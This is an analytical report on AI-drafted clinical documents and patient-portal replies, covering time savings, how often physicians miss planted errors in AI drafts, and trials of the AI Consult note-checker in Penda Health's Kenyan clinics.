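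The drafts' omissions are more worrying than the amount of editing a clinician would do. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but the three small models the team ran on the hospital's messages did so in only 2% of drafts when they had no special instructions. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians gave one in 34% of replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) gives an example from the study. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she had persistent nausea. Her physician asked whether she could be pregnant, but the model suggested changes to her diet, and tidying the wording of its reply would not have fixed that.

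Changing the prompt partly solves this problem. When the researchers described in the prompt the eight themes that clinicians cover in their replies, the share of drafts with a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%. But the models still offered too many assessments, which appeared in 94% of drafts with this prompt.

Notes of medical visits can need the opposite kind of editing. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* looked at 248 notes that a tool had written from recordings. Doctors added 18,140 words to the tool's 44,589 and deleted 2,274, so they added about eight words for every one they removed. This is likely because such a tool works only from what people say aloud, and doctors don't usually say everything they notice or suspect. Only 20 of the 63 doctors with access to the tool used it, so these edits come from people who were willing to work with it.

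### Does the editing use up the time saved?

AI drafts often seem to save time on patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), from New York University, used system logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Turnaround was 6.76% shorter with AI drafts. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the time saved was about 20 seconds a message, in a dataset of more than 55,000 messages.

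Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, so roughly one reply in five starts from a draft and saves 20 seconds. If the clinician spends just five seconds reading each of the other four drafts before rejecting it, that cancels the saving. The researchers could not tell how often people read the drafts they rejected, but estimated that reading a draft as well as the patient's message adds 135% to the reading time. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

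The 7% may not be entirely due to the drafts either. Staff chose when to use a draft, and they probably used them more often for simple messages, which are quicker to answer anyway. The study was observational, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Earlier pilots with GPT-4 found no time savings. At UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* compared 122 physicians who were randomly assigned to receive the drafts earlier or later. Access to drafts was associated with longer reading times and longer replies, but no change in reply times. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* also found no change in the time spent reading, writing or replying, but staff reported a lower task load and less emotional exhaustion. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure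 messaging through patient portals*, describe the same pattern across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, and the measured savings were inconsistent even though many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which is a real benefit but doesn't free time for other patients.

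Results look somewhat better for visit notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted the time for reviewing and editing, and found a significant reduction of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.99), apparently measured in standard deviations. The saving did not differ significantly between study designs. But results varied far more between studies than chance would explain (I² = 93.3%), and they were lopsided in a way that often means disappointing studies went unpublished. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one clinic should expect.

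The time saved can be small. *Validating Digital Scribes* cites an experiment with 21 clinicians in which the median time to summarise a consultation fell 8%, from 202 seconds to 186. The American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* concludes from early studies that AI scribes reduce mental effort but save only a few minutes a day.

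AI can also make a document available sooner without reducing the work of writing it. In a network of emergency departments, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. Across all notes, active editing time was 22 seconds shorter per note with AI, but the clinicians who use AI most may already be quicker writers. Among 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with the tool and some without, median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 minutes without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These clinicians finished their AI-assisted notes sooner because they started them sooner. Earlier notes help the next doctor, but the hospital would not need fewer clinician hours.

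This comparison within clinicians is more convincing than the raw one, but a clinician may still choose the tool for certain kinds of patient. Only a trial that assigns the tool at random, by clinician or by visit, can rule that out.

The evidence on medical images is also mixed. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance cut the time to read a brain MRI report from 61 seconds to 53, with junior radiologists reporting more benefit. In another study, an open-source model drafted the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report. Editing its drafts took 18.3 seconds and changed 12.3 words, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for the radiologist baseline. An impression is only a few lines long, and a radiologist who has already worked out the findings can write it quickly, so there was little time to save. Huang and colleagues found only 11 studies with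 usable data on workload and rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

### What newer models change

Most of these results come from models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the Takeda drafts in late 2024, GPT-4.1 wrote the Spanish discharge reports, and the early message pilots used GPT-4. Newer models will probably make fewer outright mistakes, such as giving a NOAEL for a study on cells, and should be better at keeping to a length limit or a list of required contents. The error counts and quality scores above are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how well a current model would do with good instructions.

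The time savings are less likely to change. AutoIND already needed at most 3.7 of the estimated 100 hours, so a model that wrote instantly would save no more than that. Any further savings have to come from revision and checking. Better drafts would need less revision, but somebody would still have to read them and compare them with thousands of pages of study reports, which takes about as long whether there are two errors or 20. Reviewers may also find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare.

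Some of the other problems don't depend on the model either. If nobody asked the patient about allergies, no model can find the answer in the record. The Dartmouth study used models from 2025, and the best of them already wrote replies about as close to a clinician's as another clinician's would be. Improving on that probably requires information about the individual clinician's preferences more than it requires a stronger model.

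A new model can also respond differently to old instructions. In the Dartmouth tests, describing the eight themes in the prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.23 to 0.26 but lowered Claude's from 0.25 to 0.22. With only 100 test messages, differences this small could be noise. But they are a reason to repeat the measurements after an upgrade, even if the new model is better on average.

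## How often do experts miss errors in AI drafts?

In a simulation with planted errors, doctors missed about two thirds of the serious mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Experiments with other kinds of AI advice have found both smaller and larger effects, depending on the experts' experience and what the researchers counted. Most of these findings come from simulations, so they are better evidence that AI can mislead experts than of how many errors reach patients.

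### Four errors in 18 messages

Biro and colleagues (2025), writing in npj Digital Medicine, recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft had a typing error in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

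In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in AI-generated replies. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about a child. One physician fixed all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one uncorrected.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft without fixing the error. This matters for hospitals that monitor AI drafts by how much clinicians change them, a measure that Guo and colleagues found to be common in research on patient messages. If a doctor only adds a greeting to a dangerous reply, the system still records an edit.

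Nineteen physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 said they reduced mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one physician had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient a draft containing an error. Clinicians' opinions are therefore poor evidence that a drafting tool is safe.

Every physician worked with drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without a draft. A physician replying alone might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug, but would be unlikely to make the same typing error.

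### Does training protect reviewers?

An obvious remedy is to teach reviewers how models go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

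The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, these errors were to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the model.

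Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. In the preprint, physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

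These appear to be averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points, which is a large effect given that reading the advice was optional.

However, some of the loss may come from missing out on good advice. The comparison group received mostly correct recommendations and probably benefited from them. Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A larger simulation suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy to well below the participants' unaided level.

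*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial also had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the harm, if any, the training prevented. The 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians, so a training certificate is no evidence that a reviewer catches errors. To find out whether its own course works, an organisation would have to compare trained and untrained reviewers on the same flawed drafts.

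### Does experience help more?

Experience seems to protect reviewers better, at least when the AI's error is large. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases. The residents read reports instead of viewing images, so the task was closer to document review than most radiology experiments are. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists corrected them and agreed on the right answers.

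Each report came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The researchers made two versions of every case, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, then classified the finding and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

Residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was suitable and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of this drop came from the ten residents in their first three years of training, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% in cancer cases. The accuracy of the ten advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

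Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median of 1, while the early-stage residents gave them 3, compared with 4 for the suitable ones. The early-stage residents found the wrong estimates less convincing, but often still chose the wrong treatment.

An earlier experiment gives less reason to rely on experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. As Sánchez describes it, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

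The two studies' results may differ because half of the risk estimates in the breast imaging cases were wrong, many of them obviously, while Dratsch's readers had first seen ten suggestions they could trust. Working with a good drafting model is more like the second situation. There were only ten advanced residents, all at one stage of one training programme, so their result is weak evidence for letting senior staff check drafts without further safeguards.

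### How well did people check dictated notes?

Doctors had to check text produced by speech recognition long before LLMs wrote notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes dictated at two US health organisations in 2016. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after two people had checked each note. O'Kane and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference.

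First, a professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text, which reduced the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%. The physician then reviewed and signed the note, which reduced the share to 7.8%. The notes contained 468 significant errors before correction, 41 after the transcriptionists' corrections and 21 after the physicians' review. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors they were given, and the physicians removed 49%.

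This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because the errors left for them were ones a professional had already missed. But finding errors is a transcriptionist's job, while doctors have to do it between patients. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* cites the same study as evidence that some clinicians don't review their notes thoroughly, if at all, and complains that some records are still marked "dictated but not read". A clinic where only the doctor checks the AI's notes has no reason to expect the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

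The researchers missed errors too. Two annotators searched a subset of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the missed errors were minor, but the annotators missed them without the time pressure of waiting patients, so even a dedicated checker should not expect to find every error.

Speech recognition errors are probably also easier to notice than LLM errors. The software once turned the epilepsy drug lamotrigine into "layman will try", which is obviously a mistake. Errors that read normally are more dangerous. One doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed, but the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed". The transcriptionist and the doctor both missed this, so the signed note had the patient taking the drug every four hours regardless of pain.

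### Why do reviewers miss errors?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, but have tested only some of them, and mostly on tasks other than checking a document.

The best-tested bias is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. The AI's estimate influenced their final answer almost as much as their own earlier estimate. Overall they became more accurate, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement.

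That 7% counts only experts who had already reached the right answer by themselves and then gave it up, so it isn't directly comparable with the two thirds in Biro's study. A doctor who opens a drafted reply usually hasn't formed an answer yet, so has nothing to check the draft against. The experiment found anchoring on numbers, and whole paragraphs probably have a similar effect, but it didn't test that.

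Experts also anchor on advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. A wrong draft from a respected colleague may therefore be as misleading as one from an AI, and comparing AI drafts with an imaginary human process in which reviewers catch every error makes the AI look worse than it is.

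Another popular explanation is that reviewers read confidence and good grammar as signs that the content is right. This is plausible, but Sánchez found no direct test of it. A proper test would give two groups the same errors, one in polished prose and the other in clumsy prose. The nearest experiment, *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), tested speech. Its 81 participants, all members of the public, changed their initial diagnosis in 45.7% of trials in which an AI contradicted it, with no detectable difference between a human-like and a machine-like voice. However, both voices spoke the same words, and the listeners weren't experts.

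Reviewers may also become less watchful when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their result, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But all of their physicians saw the same mix, so the study can't confirm this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to vary the error rate, for example by giving one group an error in every fifth draft and another group an error in every fiftieth.

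The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Rosbach's experiment, a time limit did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger, and they relied more on the AI. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some tasks and reduced it in others. Haste can't be the only reason experts miss errors, since the physicians in the NEJM AI trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. More time may help reviewers, but only if they use it to consult something other than the draft.

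Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. An eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, which Sánchez reviews, tested a similar problem with images. Readers found 71% of cancers unaided, but only 39% when aided by an AI that had failed to mark those same cancers. They apparently took the missing marks to mean there was nothing to find. These readers could still see the complete image, whereas someone who reviews a toxicology summary without opening the study reports sees only the summary.

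Even so, we can't yet say how much harder omissions are to catch in a draft. In Biro's study, most physicians missed the mistyped medicine too, although it was visible. The study tested only four errors, which is too few to rank types of error.

Finally, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that reviewers are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check. A reviewer of a drug application may start by checking every number but eventually check only those that look odd.

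### Can a worse reviewer still mean a better document?

The residual-error formula implies that a good enough draft can make up for a less attentive reviewer. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a clinic that sends 1,000 replies drafted by each of three successive AI models.

| Model | Errors in the drafts | Share the doctors find | Errors found | Errors sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
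| First | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 40 | 30% | 12 | 28 |
| Third | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

The doctors catch a smaller share of errors each time, but fewer errors reach patients because the drafts improve faster than the checking gets worse.

The better an organisation's checking is to begin with, the more it can lose if reviewers become less careful. The physicians in Biro's study already missed two thirds of the errors, so if they stopped reading the drafts altogether, they would miss only one and a half times as many. A new model that made fewer than two thirds as many errors would more than compensate. But if a reviewer who finds 90% of errors started finding only a third, the share missed would rise from 10% to 67%, and the new drafts would need to contain less than 15% as many errors for the finished document to have fewer than before.

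Breast screening provides evidence that AI support can improve overall detection. A Swedish trial that Sánchez describes randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. Some may well have overlooked cancers because the AI did, as in the eye-tracking study, but overall they found more. Screening differs from drafting because a radiologist can inspect a marked spot immediately, so the trial only shows that such a gain is possible.

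A fall in attention is a risk even when fewer errors reach patients overall. Suppose an update to the third model quadruples its errors from ten to 40, and nobody tells the doctors. If they still find only 10%, they will send 36 errors to patients, more than the 28 that more alert doctors sent with the second model. The clinic would also find out late, because it relies on the same doctors to notice that the drafts have got worse.

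### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

These experiments are small, so their miss rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for doctors like them runs from about 41% to 85%, though even 41% would be worrying for a missed blood clot. The number of errors is a bigger limitation than the number of doctors, because four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in patient messages. The instruction to make errors subtle in the NEJM AI trial suggests that researchers can also pick errors that are unusually hard to spot. One can also object that the experiments contain far more errors than a real AI tool would produce.

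The second point confuses how often models make errors with how often doctors miss them. Biro and colleagues planted an error in 22% of drafts, so their study lets us estimate only the miss rate. At that artificial error rate, about 148 of every 1,000 replies would go out with a serious error. If only 2% of real drafts contained one and doctors still missed two thirds, the figure would be about 13. That is a much smaller problem, though still considerable for a health system that answers thousands of messages a day. If reviewers do become less watchful when errors are rare, the experiments underestimate the share they miss in practice.

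Other artificial features could bias the results in either direction. Participants may be less careful because they know no real patient will suffer, or more careful because they know researchers are watching. They also don't know the patient, and in real life that knowledge might alert them to a wrong drug.

Some field data are more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. They apparently rejected the other three quarters, a far higher detection rate than in Biro's study. The clinicians had access to the tracing, which a trained clinician can check quickly.

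Other field data suggest that experts' ability to check could decline over time. Sánchez describes four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. Working without AI, their 19 experienced endoscopists found growths in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

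Live pilots of LLM-drafted patient messages have mainly measured use, editing and time. Nobody seems to have published a count of the errors that clinicians missed in LLM drafts in routine use. Getting one would require comparing signed documents with their sources, as Zhou and colleagues did when they replayed the original recordings of 217 dictations.

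## How well does AI check what others have written?

Because people miss so many errors, organisations have begun to use AI for some of the checking. In clinics in Kenya, an AI checker helped clinicians write better notes, but two large studies did not show that it made patients healthier. The checker also left many errors unflagged, so a document that passes an AI check may still be wrong.

### How does a checker work?

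An AI checker compares a finished or growing document with source material, a set of rules or other parts of the same record. It lists suspected problems, usually by severity, and a person decides what to do about each one.

The best-studied example is AI Consult, which belongs to Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician completes an important field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far, without the patient's name. The prompt includes a summary of the relevant guidelines, a definition of each severity level and some examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can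 open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the note unchanged. If they change it, the model checks it again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed a low haemoglobin level and unusually small red cells, but whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. The model flagged the untreated anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. Human reviewers find omissions hard to spot, but the model could find this one because the evidence was elsewhere in the same record.

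A checker of this kind works only from what the clinician types, so if a patient mentions chest pain and the clinician doesn't write it down, the model can't flag it. The check can also come too late. Penda considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back.

### Fewer errors in the notes

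Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study is usually cited as covering 39,849 visits, but the groups in the paper add up to 39,579. Somebody probably swapped two digits, since OpenAI's web page gives 20,859 visits with the tool and the paper gives 20,589. The difference doesn't affect the main results, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

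Clinicians with AI Consult, a checker that ran in every visit, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits in which doctors found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%.

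OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, which built the tool. Random assignment and blinded raters make it harder for these interests to affect the result, but two features of the design probably made the tool look better.

The doctors on the panel judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer could look careless. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better recording of the same care.

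Second, Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool. It assigned experienced colleagues to help them, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The later 13% reduction was the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. An organisation that introduces a checker without coaching should probably expect a result closer to the first month's.

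The study also recorded the last colour the model gave for each part of a visit, including visits in which the model's output was hidden from the clinician. The table shows how often the doctors found an error in each group.

| Last colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

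The colours are informative for diagnosis and treatment, where the doctors found about twice as many errors after a red as after a green, but they are no use for tests. Even for treatment, the doctors found an error in a third of the visits that the model had rated green, so a green rating is not sufficient clearance.

Some of those disagreements may be the doctors' mistakes. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). What counts as a treatment error in a short clinical note is partly a matter of opinion. A checker's performance would be easier to measure on factual errors, such as a wrong weight in a master production record.

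### Did patients do better?

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was more independent and examined patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own. The trial was cluster-randomised, so all of an officer's patients were in the same group.

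The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who did not know which group each patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Strangely, the two results point in opposite directions, though chance could explain either difference.

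The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients at those clinics can have more failures even if the tool helps.

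| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, yet the overall failure rate is higher with it, an example of Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares similar groups, but it depends on a statistical model and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

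Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted estimate, and the article does not make clear that more treatments actually failed in the group with the tool.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The officers with AI Consult wrote better records. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool.

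This didn't produce a visible benefit partly because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, and the trial was large enough to detect a halving of that rate, but not a much smaller drop. Suppose the tool prevents a treatment error in 7% of visits, as in the earlier study, and one such error in 50 leads to treatment failure. The tool would then prevent about seven failures among the 4,693 patients in the trial's tool group. Two groups of this size can easily differ by 14 failures by chance, so the trial could not have detected a benefit this small. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

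A better note also doesn't always mean the patient got better care. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a fuller treatment plan may contain the model's wording without any change in what the patient received. The trial found no clear difference in what officers prescribed for patients with a fever. Among these 315 patients, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

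Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy who clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. Finding the defect early could matter a great deal, but if she had missed it, the boy might not have counted as a treatment failure within two weeks.

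Patients' behaviour can make good care look bad. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whom the panel thought had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients want medicine whether or not they need it. A checker that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to go to another clinic.

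The trial is also weak evidence about rare harms. Alastair Denniston, another of its researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. But according to its paper, the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm, and finding no difference does not establish equal safety.

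### Did clinicians follow the right advice?

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

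That figure includes many clinicians who followed at least part of the advice, since they rejected it in only 232 cases and the other 484 or more of the 716 unjustified decisions came after they had accepted some or all of it. Perhaps they often did the easy part, such as adding a line to the note, and skipped the harder part, such as ordering a test.

The panel looked only at alerts, so its review doesn't show how many errors the model missed. Even safe advice isn't always worth the interruption. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found about half of the recommendations helpful and the others seldom wrong.

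*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* concludes that clinicians using an earlier version of AI Consult, which they had to open by clicking a button, were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those 115 cases (58%), at least part of that advice appeared in the final note. The tool led clinicians to reduce a risk in their original notes in only 22% of the cases where it could have helped.

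The comparison may exaggerate the problem. When the researchers re-examined the advice rated most dangerous, they found that most of it omitted a needed objection, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "follow" such advice without changing anything, whereas following helpful advice required a change. But a checker's approval of a mistake still does harm if the clinician would otherwise have reconsidered.

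The study also shows why an organisation shouldn't rely only on its own audit. Early on, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 outputs from the same version of the tool and found none harmful. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about one in 3,000. The team was almost certainly using a more lenient definition of harm, unless the tool had become much worse in a few months.

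### How accuracy can hide a useless checker

Errors are often rare, which makes ordinary accuracy scores misleading. Zhou, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication*, used Phi-3.5, a small language model, to look for omissions in transcripts of consultations about the common cold. The model checked whether the doctor had asked about daily habits such as smoking, asked about medical history, and carried out a physical examination. The paper reports an average accuracy of 90.09% and concludes that the model performs well at identifying missed information.

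We can work out the counts from the published rates, which fit a set of 74 consultations. The doctors had left out 18 of the 222 items, and the model caught ten of these omissions, all concerning daily habits. It missed all three cases in which the doctor had not taken a medical history and the one case without a physical examination. It also raised 14 false alarms. A program that always answered "nothing is missing" would have been right about 204 of the 222 items (91.9%), more than the model.

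Two other measures avoid this problem. Sensitivity is the share of documents with an error that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of documents without an error that it leaves unflagged. Even if a checker does well on both, most of its flags can be false alarms.

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 documents through a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of the documents contain a serious error. The checker flags 18 of the 20 bad documents. It also flags 10% of the 980 good ones, which is 98 documents. That makes 116 alerts, of which 18, or about one in six, are right. In general, if p is the share of documents with a serious error:

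share of alerts that are right = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Raising sensitivity to 99% would increase the share of correct alerts only from 16% to 17%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms from 98 to about ten, and 65% of the alerts would be correct.

Better drafts make the alerts less reliable. If only 0.5% of the documents contained a serious error, the same checker would still raise 104 alerts, but only four or five would be right. If half of the documents contained one, 90% of the alerts would be right. This may partly explain why the Kenyan panel approved of so many red alerts, since the clinics' notes contained many problems. A drug company with careful writers would probably get a smaller share of useful alerts from the same checker.

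### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop taking alerts seriously, which is called alert fatigue. In the example with 116 alerts, a reviewer would see more than five false alarms for every real error. If they dismissed half of the alerts without looking, they would on average catch nine of the 20 serious errors instead of 18, even though the checker would still have 90% sensitivity when tested on its own.

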